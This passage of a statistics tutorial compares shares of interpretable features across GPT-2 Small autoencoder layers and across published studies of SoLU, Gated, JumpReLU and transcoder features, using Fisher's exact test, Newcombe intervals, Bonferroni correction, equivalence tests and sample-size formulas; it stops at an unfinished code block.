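If both true shares were 84%, the raters would accept 29 or more features in layer 2 in 3.6% of samples, and 21 or fewer in layer 7 in 4.0% of samples. Each result is just plausible on its own, but both would occur together in only about one pair of samples in 700. Checking whether the confidence intervals overlap doesn't account for this, because it treats each layer separately.

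Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list the inference from overlap to "no significant difference" among the common misinterpretations of confidence intervals. In their example, two 95% intervals run from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84. They overlap, yet a test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no difference. It is unrelated to the true share $p$.)

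Two 95% intervals can overlap even when a test finds a difference, because the standard error of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. Suppose two independent estimates are normally distributed with the same standard error $s$. Each interval extends $1.96s$ to either side, so the intervals separate only when the estimates are more than $3.92s$ apart. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{s^2+s^2} \approx 1.41s$, so a test at the 5% level finds a difference when the gap exceeds $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.77s$. For any gap between $2.77s$ and $3.92s$, the intervals overlap although the test finds a difference.

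Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is a stricter standard than the usual 5% test. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a p-value of about 0.01 for two 95% intervals that just touch. The intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm (the distance from the estimate to one end of the interval) before the p-value reaches 0.05. *Multisensory integration of stimulus-driven and goal-driven signals during urgent saccadic choices*, a study of eye movements, uses non-overlap as its criterion for a "decidedly different" result, after numerical experiments gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.01 for intervals that touch.

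Checking whether two intervals overlap is closer to a 5% significance test with 84% intervals than with 95% intervals. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, repeatedly drew two samples from the same population and counted how often their intervals overlapped. In a typical run of 10,000 pairs, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time and the 84% intervals overlapped 95.4% of the time. They simulated only log-normal data but thought 84% intervals might also work for other distributions.

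Checking whether 84% Clopper–Pearson intervals overlap happens to work for the two pairs of layers examined most closely here. Layer 2's interval starts at 86.8% and layer 7's ends at 81.8%, so they don't overlap. Layer 3's interval, based on the raters accepting 23 of 30 features, ends at 87.2% and still overlaps with layer 2's.

Conversely, Greenland and colleagues note that if one 95% interval contains the other group's estimate, the p-value for the difference is above 0.05. This rule assumes normally distributed estimates, so it is approximate here. For example, layer 7's interval contains layer 5's observed share of 80%, so no separate test is needed to see that 24 and 21 of 30 are compatible. Neither rule applies to layers 2 and 7, because their intervals overlap but neither contains the other layer's observed share.

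### Fisher's exact test for layers 2 and 7

Fisher's exact test compares two proportions directly. The raters gave 60 verdicts for layers 2 and 7, of which 50 were yes and 10 were no. The test treats these totals as fixed and calculates how likely each split of the ten noes between the layers would be if both had the same true share.

The unknown share drops out of the calculation. If both layers have true share $p$, any particular set of 10 rejected features among the 60 has probability $p^{50}(1-p)^{10}$. All such sets are equally likely, whatever $p$ is. The probability that exactly $k$ of the ten noes fall in layer 2 is therefore a matter of counting:

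$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{30}{10-k}}{\binom{60}{10}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes sampling without replacement from a small dictionary.

| Noes in layer 2 | Noes in layer 7 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.0057 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.0338 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.1096 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.2158 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2694 |

The remaining five splits mirror the first five. The raters' verdicts split one to nine. Only a split of none to ten is more extreme in the same direction, and together the two have a probability of $0.0057 + 0.0004 = 0.0061$. A researcher who had no reason to expect layer 2 to score higher must also count the two mirror-image splits, which doubles the p-value to 0.012. This is fairly strong evidence that the layers differ, even though their intervals overlap.

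The test assumes that the two samples are independent, which is true for features drawn separately from two dictionaries. If the same thirty items had been judged twice, for example by two raters, the verdicts would come in pairs, and a paired test such as McNemar's would be appropriate instead.

### How large the difference could be

A p-value doesn't tell a reader how far apart the shares may be. For that one needs an interval for the difference. Robert Newcombe's method of 1998 builds one from two Wilson intervals. Let $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ be the observed shares, with Wilson limits $l_1, u_1$ and $l_2, u_2$. The limits for the difference are

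$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) - \sqrt{(\hat p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_2 - \hat p_2)^2}$$

$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) + \sqrt{(u_1 - \hat p_1)^2 + (\hat p_2 - l_2)^2}$$

For the higher share minus the lower share, the lower limit of the difference uses the distance from the higher share down to its lower limit and the distance from the lower share up to its upper limit. The upper limit of the difference uses the other two distances. Both calculations square the distances before adding them and then take the square root. Checking whether the two intervals overlap amounts to adding the distances without squaring them, which overstates the uncertainty in the difference.

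The Wilson interval runs from 83.3% to 99.4% for layer 2 and from 52.1% to 83.3% for layer 7. Layer 2's observed share is 13.3 points above its lower limit, and layer 7's is 13.3 points below its upper limit, so the lower limit for the difference is $26.7 - \sqrt{13.3^2 + 13.3^2} = 7.8$ points. The distances to the other two limits are 2.7 and 17.9 points, which makes the upper limit $26.7 + 18.1 = 44.8$ points. Layer 2's share of interpretable features is therefore between 8 and 45 points higher than layer 7's. By coincidence, the two Wilson intervals almost touch at 83.3%, and Fisher's p-value of 0.012 is close to the value expected under Cumming's rule for touching intervals.

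Bowyer and colleagues describe Newcombe's interval as a better method than the normal approximation but harder to implement. The code is still short:

```python
from math import hypot
from scipy.stats import binomtest, fisher_exact

a, b, n = 29, 21, 30
fisher_exact([[a, b], [n - a, n - b]]).pvalue        # 0.012

w1 = binomtest(a, n).proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")
w2 = binomtest(b, n).proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")
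d = (a - b) / n
d - hypot(a / n - w1.low, w2.high - b / n)           # 0.078
d + hypot(w1.high - a / n, b / n - w2.low)           # 0.448
```

Newcombe's interval is approximate. A researcher who wants guaranteed coverage of at least 95% can compute a 97.5% Clopper–Pearson interval for each layer. The lower limit for the difference is the first layer's lower limit minus the second layer's upper limit, and the upper limit is the first layer's upper limit minus the second layer's lower limit. Each layer's interval excludes its true share in at most 2.5% of samples, so both contain the true shares in at least 95% of samples. Whenever both do, the true difference lies between the resulting limits.

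*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) uses this construction to compare error rates between groups of people, and notes that the guarantee holds even if the two rates are dependent. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, build a similar interval for two AI models tested on the same tasks. They put exact binomial bounds on the share of tasks that only the first model solved and the share that only the second solved.

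Guaranteeing the coverage makes the interval for the difference wide. The 97.5% intervals are 80.5% to 99.96% for layer 2 and 48.0% to 86.8% for layer 7, so the interval for the difference runs from −6 to +52 points. It includes zero, although Fisher's test, which also has a guaranteed error rate, rejects equality. Subtracting the limits repeats the mistake of the visual check, because it allows for the largest errors in both samples at once. The method can still detect a very large difference. For layer 8, where 18 of 30 features were judged interpretable, the upper limit of the 97.5% interval is 79.3%, about one point below the lower limit for layer 2.

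### A borderline pair

Raters accepted 23 of 30 features in layer 3, two more than in layer 7. Comparing layer 3 with layer 2 gives a Fisher p-value of 0.052, so someone who applied the 5% rule mechanically would report that layer 2 differs from layer 7 but not from layer 3.

There is no evidence of a difference between layers 3 and 7, although that summary would suggest one. Fisher's exact test comparing 23 of 30 with 21 of 30 gives a p-value of 0.77. Greenland and colleagues warn against treating results on opposite sides of 0.05 as conflicting, and recommend testing the difference between them directly.

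The p-value of 0.052 is also partly due to the test. Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test guarantees its error rate at every sample size but, like Clopper–Pearson, tends to be overly conservative in small samples. Both are conservative because counts are whole numbers. Layers 2 and 3 have eight noes between them. A split of one to seven gives a p-value of 0.052, and the next more extreme split, none to eight, gives 0.005. With eight noes in total, a test at the 5% level therefore rejects a true hypothesis of equality only 0.5% of the time.

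Unconditional exact tests avoid much of this. They consider every possible pair of counts, not only those with the observed total number of noes. For each possible common share, they calculate the probability of a result at least as extreme, and they take the highest of these probabilities as the p-value. Barnard's test and Boschloo's test are the best-known versions. Boschloo's test ranks results by their Fisher p-value, and its p-value is never higher than Fisher's. For layers 2 and 3, Boschloo's test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

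Other methods also show a difference here. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 2 to 38 percentage points. The normal-approximation test, which divides the difference by its standard error, calculated as if both layers had the same share, gives a p-value of 0.023.

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that one layer's true share is higher, which Bowyer and colleagues consider a main advantage of the approach. With uniform priors, the probability that layer 2 has the higher share is 98.7% against layer 3 and 99.7% against layer 7. They also cite a 1969 result by Altham that explains why Fisher's exact test is conservative. The test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with two extreme priors, one favouring high shares and the other low ones. For layers 2 and 7, the one-sided p-value of 0.0061 is exactly the probability that a draw from $\text{Beta}(22, 9)$ exceeds one from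 $\text{Beta}(29, 2)$. The first distribution also gives the upper Clopper–Pearson limit for layer 7, and the second gives the lower limit for layer 2.

So the evidence that layers 2 and 3 differ is moderate, and somewhat weaker than for layers 2 and 7. But all of these calculations treat each pair as if someone had chosen it before seeing the data.

### Sixty-six pairs

Twelve layers make $12 \times 11/2 = 66$ pairs. If all twelve had the same true share and each test had an error rate of exactly 5%, about three pairs would appear to differ by chance. The probability of at least one false difference would be about 70%, assuming normally distributed estimates of equal precision. Fisher's test makes fewer errors than that in small samples, but the chance of a false difference still grows with the number of pairs. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues,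 2026) gives the same warning about its test of whether a language model has memorized a text. The test limits the false positive rate for each text, but not the chance of at least one false positive among many texts.

The three layers with an observed share of 97% produce nearly all of the small p-values:

| Layers 0, 2 or 4 compared with | Judged interpretable | Do the 95% intervals overlap? | Fisher p-value |
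|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 18 of 30 | no | 0.00105 |
| Layer 11 | 19 of 30 | no | 0.0025 |
| Layer 7 | 21 of 30 | yes | 0.012 |
| Layers 3, 6 and 9 | 23 of 30 | yes | 0.052 |
| Layers 5 and 10 | 24 of 30 | yes | 0.10 |
| Layer 1 | 26 of 30 | yes | 0.35 |

Layer 0 has 28 of 29 instead of 29 of 30, but the two-sided p-values are identical. The only other pair with a p-value below 0.05 is layers 1 and 8, at 0.039, which brings the total to ten of 66 pairs. The Clopper–Pearson intervals are separate in six of these pairs and overlap in the other four, which a reader who relied on overlap would have missed.

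The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to control the error rate for the whole family of tests. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the tests' individual error rates, so if each of 66 tests has an error rate of $0.05/66 = 0.00076$, the chance of any false difference is at most 5%, even though tests of pairs that share a layer are not independent.

The most extreme comparison, layer 2 against layer 8, has a Fisher p-value of 0.00105, which is above this limit, so no pair of layers differs significantly. Holm's stepwise version of the correction applies the same limit to the smallest p-value, so it gives the same result.

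Whether layers 2 and 8 differ significantly depends on the test. The normal-approximation test gives a p-value of about 0.0006, which is below the limit, but the approximation is hard to trust so far out in the tail because a common share would imply only 6.5 noes per layer. Boschloo's test doesn't rely on a normal approximation, and its p-value of about 0.0005 is also below the limit. After correcting for all 66 pairs, a researcher could claim a difference between these two layers if they had planned to use Boschloo's test, but not if they had planned to use Fisher's. Switching tests after seeing the results would undermine the guarantee.

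Wang and Sang had similarly close results when they looked back over 27 tests and applied a limit of $0.05/27$, or 0.00185. Two comparisons had p-values of 0.0019 and 0.0021. They listed both as failing the correction, based no claim on them, and acknowledged that they had not registered the correction in advance. It is sensible to report the layers the same way, because 0.00105 and 0.00076 represent nearly the same strength of evidence.

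Planning fewer comparisons would make the significance threshold less strict. A researcher interested only in neighbouring layers would have 11 pairs and a threshold of 0.0045. None of those pairs would pass, since the smallest p-value is 0.052, for layer 3 against layers 2 and 4. However, the researcher must choose the pairs before seeing the data. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) sets the same condition when it applies the correction to Clopper–Pearson limits. Researchers who want to pick the most favourable of several cut-offs must fix the list of candidates without looking at the data. Each confidence limit becomes looser as the list grows.

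For 95% confidence that the intervals for all twelve layers contain their true shares, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.6%. The lower limit for layer 2 then falls from 83% to 75%, and the upper limit for layer 8 rises from 77% to 83%. All twelve intervals now contain 80%, so the layers could all have that same true share.

### One test for all twelve layers

A researcher who only wants to know whether the layers differ at all doesn't need 66 tests. A chi-square test compares all twelve counts with what a single common share would predict. In total the raters accepted 287 of 359 features, so the best estimate of a common share is $\bar p = 287/359$, or 79.9%. With $x_i$ accepted out of $n_i$ in layer $i$, the test statistic is

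$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i} \frac{(x_i - n_i\bar p)^2}{n_i\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

Each term is the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the variance that sampling alone would produce. Layer 8 has 18 acceptances against an expected count of about 24.0, so its term is $5.98^2/4.81 = 7.4$. Layers 5 and 10 each have 24 acceptances and contribute almost nothing.

The sum is 31.4. If all 12 layers had the same true share, the sum would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of layers. It would then average 11 and would reach 31.4 or more in about one in a thousand such studies. The chi-square approximation is reasonable here because the expected number of noes is about 6 in every layer, above the customary minimum of 5.

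```python
from scipy.stats import chi2_contingency

yes = [28, 26, 29, 23, 29, 24, 23, 21, 18, 23, 24, 19]
no  = [ 1,  4,  1,  7,  1,  6,  7,  9, 12,  7,  6, 11]
chi2_contingency([yes, no])    # 31.36, p-value 0.00097, 11 degrees of freedom
```

This is good evidence that the true shares are not all equal, and it needs no correction for 66 pairs because it is one test. It detects a difference more easily than the pairwise tests because it adds up deviations from all the layers. Layers 0, 2 and 4 on the high side and layers 8 and 11 on the low side account for about nine tenths of the total.

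The observed shares for the twelve layers have a standard deviation of 12.4 percentage points. Sampling thirty features per layer would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. Variances add, so the true shares have an estimated standard deviation of $\sqrt{12.4^2 - 7.1^2}$, or about 10 points. This estimate is rough because there are only twelve layers, but it suggests that about a third of the variance in the published percentages is sampling noise.

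The counts are too noisy to rank the layers reliably. Layer 8 has the lowest count, but layer 11 has only one more accepted feature. When layer 8 is tested against each of the seven layers with counts from 19 to 24, the smallest Fisher p-value is 0.16. A chi-square test on the nine layers other than 0, 2 and 4 gives a statistic of 9.1 on 8 degrees of freedom (p = 0.33). This is not evidence that the nine are equal, because dropping the highest scorers makes the rest look more alike. The data support dividing the layers into a few where raters accept nearly every feature and a larger group where they accept perhaps three quarters, but they don't support an order within either group.

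The high counts are all in the first half of the network. In layers 0 to 5 the raters accepted 159 of 179 features, or 89%, and in layers 6 to 11 they accepted 128 of 180, or 71%. Taken at face value, the 18-point difference has a p-value of about 0.00003.

That p-value is too small, because the split was chosen after looking at the data used to test it. Twelve layers can be split in order at 11 places, and a Bonferroni correction for these raises the p-value to about 0.0003. Allowing any split into two groups would give 2,047 candidates and a corrected value of 0.06. The correction for 11 splits is more appropriate, because the middle of the network is a natural place to split it. A test for a straight-line trend needs no split. The estimated fall is 2.6 points per layer, and the uncorrected p-value is again about 0.00003.

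The two halves also overlap, since layer 3 in the first half has the same count as layers 6 and 9 in the second. Within the first half alone, the chi-square statistic is 12.4 on 5 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.03. A claim that interpretability declines with depth would need a test on newly drawn features, with the hypothesis stated before they are drawn. The autoencoders are public, so this would only take the raters' time.

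### Depth, width and sparsity

A new sample could confirm that the later dictionaries have fewer interpretable features, but it wouldn't show that depth is the reason, because the twelve autoencoders differ in more than their position in the network.

| Layer | Judged interpretable | Features in dictionary | Features active per input | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 24,576 | 3 | 99% |
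| 1 | 87% | 24,576 | 20 | 78% |
| 2 | 97% | 24,576 | 16 | 90% |
| 3 | 77% | 24,576 | 15 | 84% |
| 4 | 97% | 24,576 | 15 | 88% |
| 5 | 80% | 49,152 | 20 | 85% |
| 6 | 77% | 24,576 | 19 | 82% |
| 7 | 70% | 49,152 | 19 | 83% |
| 8 | 60% | 24,576 | 20 | 76% |
| 9 | 77% | 24,576 | 21 | 83% |
| 10 | 80% | 24,576 | 16 | 85% |
| 11 | 63% | 24,576 | 8 | 89% |

The last column is the faithfulness measure introduced earlier. A value of 0% would mean the reconstruction does no better than replacing the activations with zeros.

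The dictionaries for layers 5 and 7 are twice as wide as the others. A wider dictionary may raise the share of interpretable features by splitting them, as described earlier, or lower it by adding many rare features that are hard to explain. The comparison of layers 2 and 7, which gave p = 0.012, therefore also compares a narrow dictionary with a wide one.

The number of active features ranges from 3 in layer 0 to 21 in layer 9. It depends partly on the layer and partly on how strongly the researchers penalized activity during training. Kissane and colleagues describe a trade-off between sparsity and faithful reconstruction. They generally aimed for about 20 active features and 80% recovered performance, but thought they were probably far from the best achievable combinations because their computing resources were limited. A low share of interpretable features in one layer could therefore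 reflect a poorly tuned autoencoder.

Layer 8 fits that explanation, since it has both the lowest share of interpretable features and the lowest recovered performance, 76%. Across the twelve layers, the correlation between the two is 0.58. This is weak evidence because there are few layers and the shares are noisy, but the correlation is stronger than the one between interpretability and the number of active features, which is −0.28. The two sparsest dictionaries, for layers 0 and 11, are at opposite ends of the interpretability scale, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the pattern.

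Layers 2, 3 and 4 come closest to a controlled comparison. Their dictionaries have the same width, use 15 or 16 active features per input, and recover 84% to 90% of performance. The observed shares are 97%, 77% and 97%. If depth had a smooth effect, layer 3 should not stand out. Either layer 3 really is different, perhaps because of something in its training run, or the raters happened to draw several of its less interpretable features.

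To separate the effect of depth from other differences between dictionaries, researchers would have to train several autoencoders for every layer, with different widths and sparsity penalties, and compare matching dictionaries across layers. Dictionaries that match on one measure can still differ on another. For example, those for layers 2 and 10 both have 16 active features per input but recover 90% and 85% of performance. Raters should also see the dashboards in random order without layer labels, so that their expectations about early or late layers don't influence their verdicts.

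## Published comparisons between models, and the samples they needed

Researchers compare two kinds of network more often than two layers of the same network, to learn whether a new activation function or a new type of autoencoder produces features that people find easier to interpret. These differences are usually smaller than the 27-point difference between layers 2 and 7 of GPT-2 Small. In four published studies, people judged neurons or features from competing designs without knowing which design each came from. The studies used 50 to 300 items per design, and only the largest study found a clear overall difference.

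### A blinded comparison of activation functions

Elhage and colleagues designed the SoLU activation function to make single neurons easier to interpret. An activation function turns a neuron's input into its output, usually for each neuron separately. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, makes the neurons of a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} \cdot \text{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

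The softmax turns the inputs into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest inputs. SoLU therefore turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0) and hardly changes (4, 0, 0, 0), but it shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). As a result, a concept spread over many neurons comes out much weaker than one concentrated in a single neuron. On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, so the researchers added a normalization step, which restored the performance.

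"Softmax Linear Units" compares ordinary models with SoLU models, using one pair at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). The largest models had about 50 billion parameters. Some of the paper's authors evaluated a mixed set of 60 random neurons from each of the ten models, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, an evaluator spent one to two minutes reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

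The paper gives percentages without counts, so the counts in this table are inferred from the rounded percentages. At 64 layers, the only counts out of 60 that round to the published 33% and 42% are 20 and 25. For the four smaller sizes together, the paper gives only approximate shares, 35% and 60%.

| Size | Ordinary model | 95% interval | SoLU model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One size, 1 to 40 layers | about 21 of 60 | 23% to 48% | about 36 of 60 | 47% to 72% |
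| Those four sizes pooled | about 84 of 240 | 29% to 41% | about 144 of 240 | 53% to 66% |
| 64 layers | 20 of 60 | 22% to 47% | 25 of 60 | 29% to 55% |

The evidence is strong for the smaller models. At a single size, the two Clopper–Pearson intervals just overlap, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01. Pooling the four sizes gives a p-value below one in a million and a Newcombe interval of 16 to 33 percentage points for the gain. These calculations treat the evaluators as interchangeable, although one of them had a stricter standard than the other two.

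The researchers also tested 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalization step but not SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the other two, and they suggested that normalization alone may bring some but not all of the benefit. That is about 28 of 60, which gives an interval of 34% to 60%. This range includes both the ordinary models' 35% and the SoLU models' 60%, so normalization could account for anywhere from almost none of the gain to all of it.

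### Whether the gain shrank in the largest model

At 64 layers, the SoLU model's share of features judged interpretable was only 8 points above the ordinary model's, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that the benefit "weakens substantially" there. This implies both that the gain is small and that it is smaller than in the other models.

The sample can't establish a gain at 64 layers. For 20 of 60 against 25 of 60, the normal-approximation test gives a p-value of 0.35 and Fisher's test gives 0.45. But Newcombe's interval for the gain runs from −9 to +25 percentage points, so the gain could be as large as the 25 points in the smaller models.

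To test whether it shrank, one compares the two gains directly. The standard error of the gain is 4.4 points for the four smaller sizes pooled and 8.8 points at 64 layers. The difference between the gains, divided by its standard error, is

$$z = \frac{25.0 - 8.3}{\sqrt{4.4^2 + 8.8^2}} = \frac{16.7}{9.8} \approx 1.7$$

The two-sided p-value is 0.09 and the 95% interval for the shrinkage runs from −3 to +36 points, so the data suggest that the gain shrank but don't establish it. Both figures are valid only if someone would have singled out the 64-layer model before seeing the results. That is plausible because it is the largest model, but a researcher who picked whichever of five sizes looked most unusual would need stronger evidence.

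There is better evidence that the SoLU models' own share fell, from 60% in the smaller models to 42% in the largest (p = 0.01). The researchers proposed that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which raters can't recognise in one or two minutes. If so, the true share of clear neurons could be the same at every size, with raters missing more of them in the largest model.

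If the smaller models' data stayed the same, an 80% chance of detecting a 17-point shrinkage would require about 290 neurons from each 64-layer model instead of 60. Rating them all would take 10 to 20 hours at one to two minutes per neuron.

### Rating Gated autoencoders in matched pairs

The penalty that keeps an autoencoder's features sparse also makes it underestimate how active they are. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed this by separating the step that decides which features are active from the step that estimates how strongly, and applying the penalty only to the first. In typical settings, their Gated autoencoders needed half as many active features as baseline autoencoders for a comparable reconstruction. The researchers then checked whether the change made the features harder to interpret.

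"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compares baseline and Gated autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, at three sites: attention layer outputs, MLP layer outputs (MLP layers alternate with attention layers), and the residual stream, which carries information between layers. For Pythia, five raters each judged one baseline and one Gated feature at each site in five layers, for a total of 150 features. For Gemma, which had three sites and four layers, six raters judged one feature from each autoencoder and a seventh judged two, for a total of 192. Raters saw the features in random order and answered yes, maybe or no. They didn't know which autoencoder a feature came from, though a technical problem meant they knew when they were rating Gemma's attention features.

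The design produces 171 matched pairs. Each pair has one baseline feature and one Gated feature from the same site and layer, judged by the same rater. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, then subtracted the baseline score from the Gated score. A strict rater lowers both scores in a pair, so differences in strictness between raters largely cancel.

| Pairs | Mean difference | 90% interval | One-sided p-value |
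|---|---|---|---|
| All 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 75 | | −0.07 to 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-7B, 96 | | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| MLP outputs, 57 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs, 57 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream, 57 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

A mean difference of 0.13 would result if 13% of features moved up by one category. The p-values come from a one-sided test of whether Gated features are more interpretable. A two-sided test would roughly double the overall p-value, to about 0.12. The intervals come from a bootstrap because a score with three levels does not follow a binomial distribution.

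The result for MLP outputs would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three sites. But the researchers reported it as a further analysis, and the result is a reason to test MLP outputs again with new features. They also found some evidence that raters judged differently, which supports the decision to match raters.

The width of the overall interval implies that the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of about 1. To detect a true difference of 0.13 with 80% probability in a two-sided test, the study would have needed about 500 pairs, three times as many as it had.

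### Comparing three architectures with 405 ratings

In a second study, *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, which set a feature's activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold and leave it unchanged otherwise. They compared this architecture with Gated autoencoders and with TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. For each architecture, they chose 27 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 9B, covering three sites, three layers and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each judged one feature from each of the 81 autoencoders, giving 405 ratings, or 135 per architecture. The raters again answered yes, maybe or no.

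The researchers concluded that people rated features from all three architectures as similarly interpretable. For the share of each answer, they reported the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a binomial distribution that treats the observed share as the true one. This interval is easy to mistake for Clopper–Pearson. If 24 of 30 features get a yes, for example, the distribution has $n = 30$ and $p = 0.8$. Those percentiles are 19 and 28, so the interval is 63.3% to 93.3%.

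The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the values of the true share that make the observed count plausible. The binomial-percentile interval instead describes how much the observed share would vary between samples if the first estimate were exactly right.

| Count | Binomial percentiles | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 63.3% to 93.3% | 61.4% to 92.3% |
| 29 of 30 | 90.0% to 100% | 82.8% to 99.9% |
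| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.4% to 100% |

The binomial-percentile interval fails in the same way as the Wald interval when nearly all verdicts agree. The percentile bootstrap gives the same interval for yes-or-no data, and Bowyer and colleagues found that, in small samples, bootstrap intervals contain the true value much less often than their stated level. With 135 ratings and a share near 80%, the binomial-percentile interval differs from Clopper–Pearson by about one percentage point at either end, so the choice of interval mattered little in this study.

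The number of ratings matters more. If the true share for one architecture were 80%, another's would have to be about 65% or lower for 135 ratings per architecture to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having the same raters judge every autoencoder probably improves those odds somewhat, but a difference of 5 percentage points would very likely have gone undetected.

### Fifty transcoder features against fifty autoencoder features

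A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. This makes it easier to trace how features in one layer influence those in another. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) checked whether transcoder features are harder to interpret. They took 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an autoencoder trained on the same layer's inputs. They shuffled all 100, judged each one from the passages that activated it most strongly, and only then looked up whether it came from the transcoder or the autoencoder.

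| Verdict | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

If only clear yes verdicts count as interpretable, the shares are 82% and 76%, with Clopper–Pearson intervals of 69% to 91% and 62% to 87%. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.62, and Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −10 to +22 points. If maybes also count, the shares are 98% and 92%, and the p-value is 0.36. A "maybe" category gives researchers two percentages they could report, so they should decide which to use before they see the results.

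Dunefsky and colleagues also recorded how many of the interpretable features were "context-free", meaning that they activated on a single token whatever the surrounding text. The transcoder's sample of 50 features had 6 of these and the autoencoder's sample of 50 had 16, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.03 for the difference. The samples therefore provide some evidence that the two models' features are of different kinds, but little evidence about whether the shares of interpretable features differ.

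The paper concludes from the verdicts that transcoder features are "approximately as interpretable" as autoencoder features. A large p-value doesn't justify that conclusion, because a small sample would probably produce a large p-value even if the shares of features judged interpretable differed by 10 percentage points.

### Showing that two shares are similar

To show that two shares are similar, a researcher first has to choose the smallest difference that would matter, called the equivalence margin $\delta$. For example, someone choosing between two autoencoders might decide that a difference of less than 10 percentage points in the share of interpretable features doesn't matter. The margin depends on what the features are for, and researchers should set it before collecting data. Otherwise they could choose one just wide enough for their result to count as similar.

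The usual procedure reverses the roles of the hypotheses by taking as the null hypothesis that the shares differ by at least $\delta$. It applies two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One must reject that the first share is lower by $\delta$ or more, and the other that it is higher by $\delta$ or more. Both tests reject when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

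For the transcoder study, the 90% Newcombe interval for the difference runs from −7 to +19 points. With a margin of 10 points, this shows that the transcoder's share is not lower by 10 points or more, a result called noninferiority, which needs only one of the two tests. It doesn't show that the two kinds of feature are equally interpretable, since the transcoder's share could be 19 points higher. Dunefsky and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether transcoders are worse, so noninferiority is the relevant question, and their data support it reasonably well for anyone who accepts that margin.

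The Gated study also supports a one-sided claim better than a two-sided one. Its 90% interval, 0 to 0.26, practically rules out that Gated features are less interpretable on average. The data therefore support Rajamanoharan and colleagues' statement that Gated features are "at least comparable". Their abstract calls the features "similarly interpretable", which the data would support only if the margin for counting them as similar were more than 0.26 on a two-point scale.

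In the JumpReLU study, two architectures with the same observed share of interpretable features could still have had different true shares. If each had an observed share of 80% from 135 ratings, the 90% interval for their difference would run from about −8 to +8 percentage points.

Proving similarity generally takes more features than detecting a difference of the same size. If two true shares are both $p$, the number of features per group for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence is approximately

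$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. For both tests to succeed in 80% of studies, each may fail in only 10%, so the formula also uses 1.282, the 90th percentile of the normal distribution. For shares of 80%, the formula gives about 275 features per group with a margin of 10 points and about 1,100 with a margin of 5 points.

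### How many features a comparison needs

The corresponding formula for detecting a difference comes from the normal-approximation test. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true shares, $\bar p$ their average, and $n$ the number of features in each group. The test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, calculated as if both groups had the share $\bar p$:

$$\text{threshold} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

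The observed gap varies around the true gap with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]/n}$. For a power of 80%, the true gap has to be 0.84 of these standard deviations above the threshold, because a normal variable is less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, or above it, in 80% of cases. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

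```python
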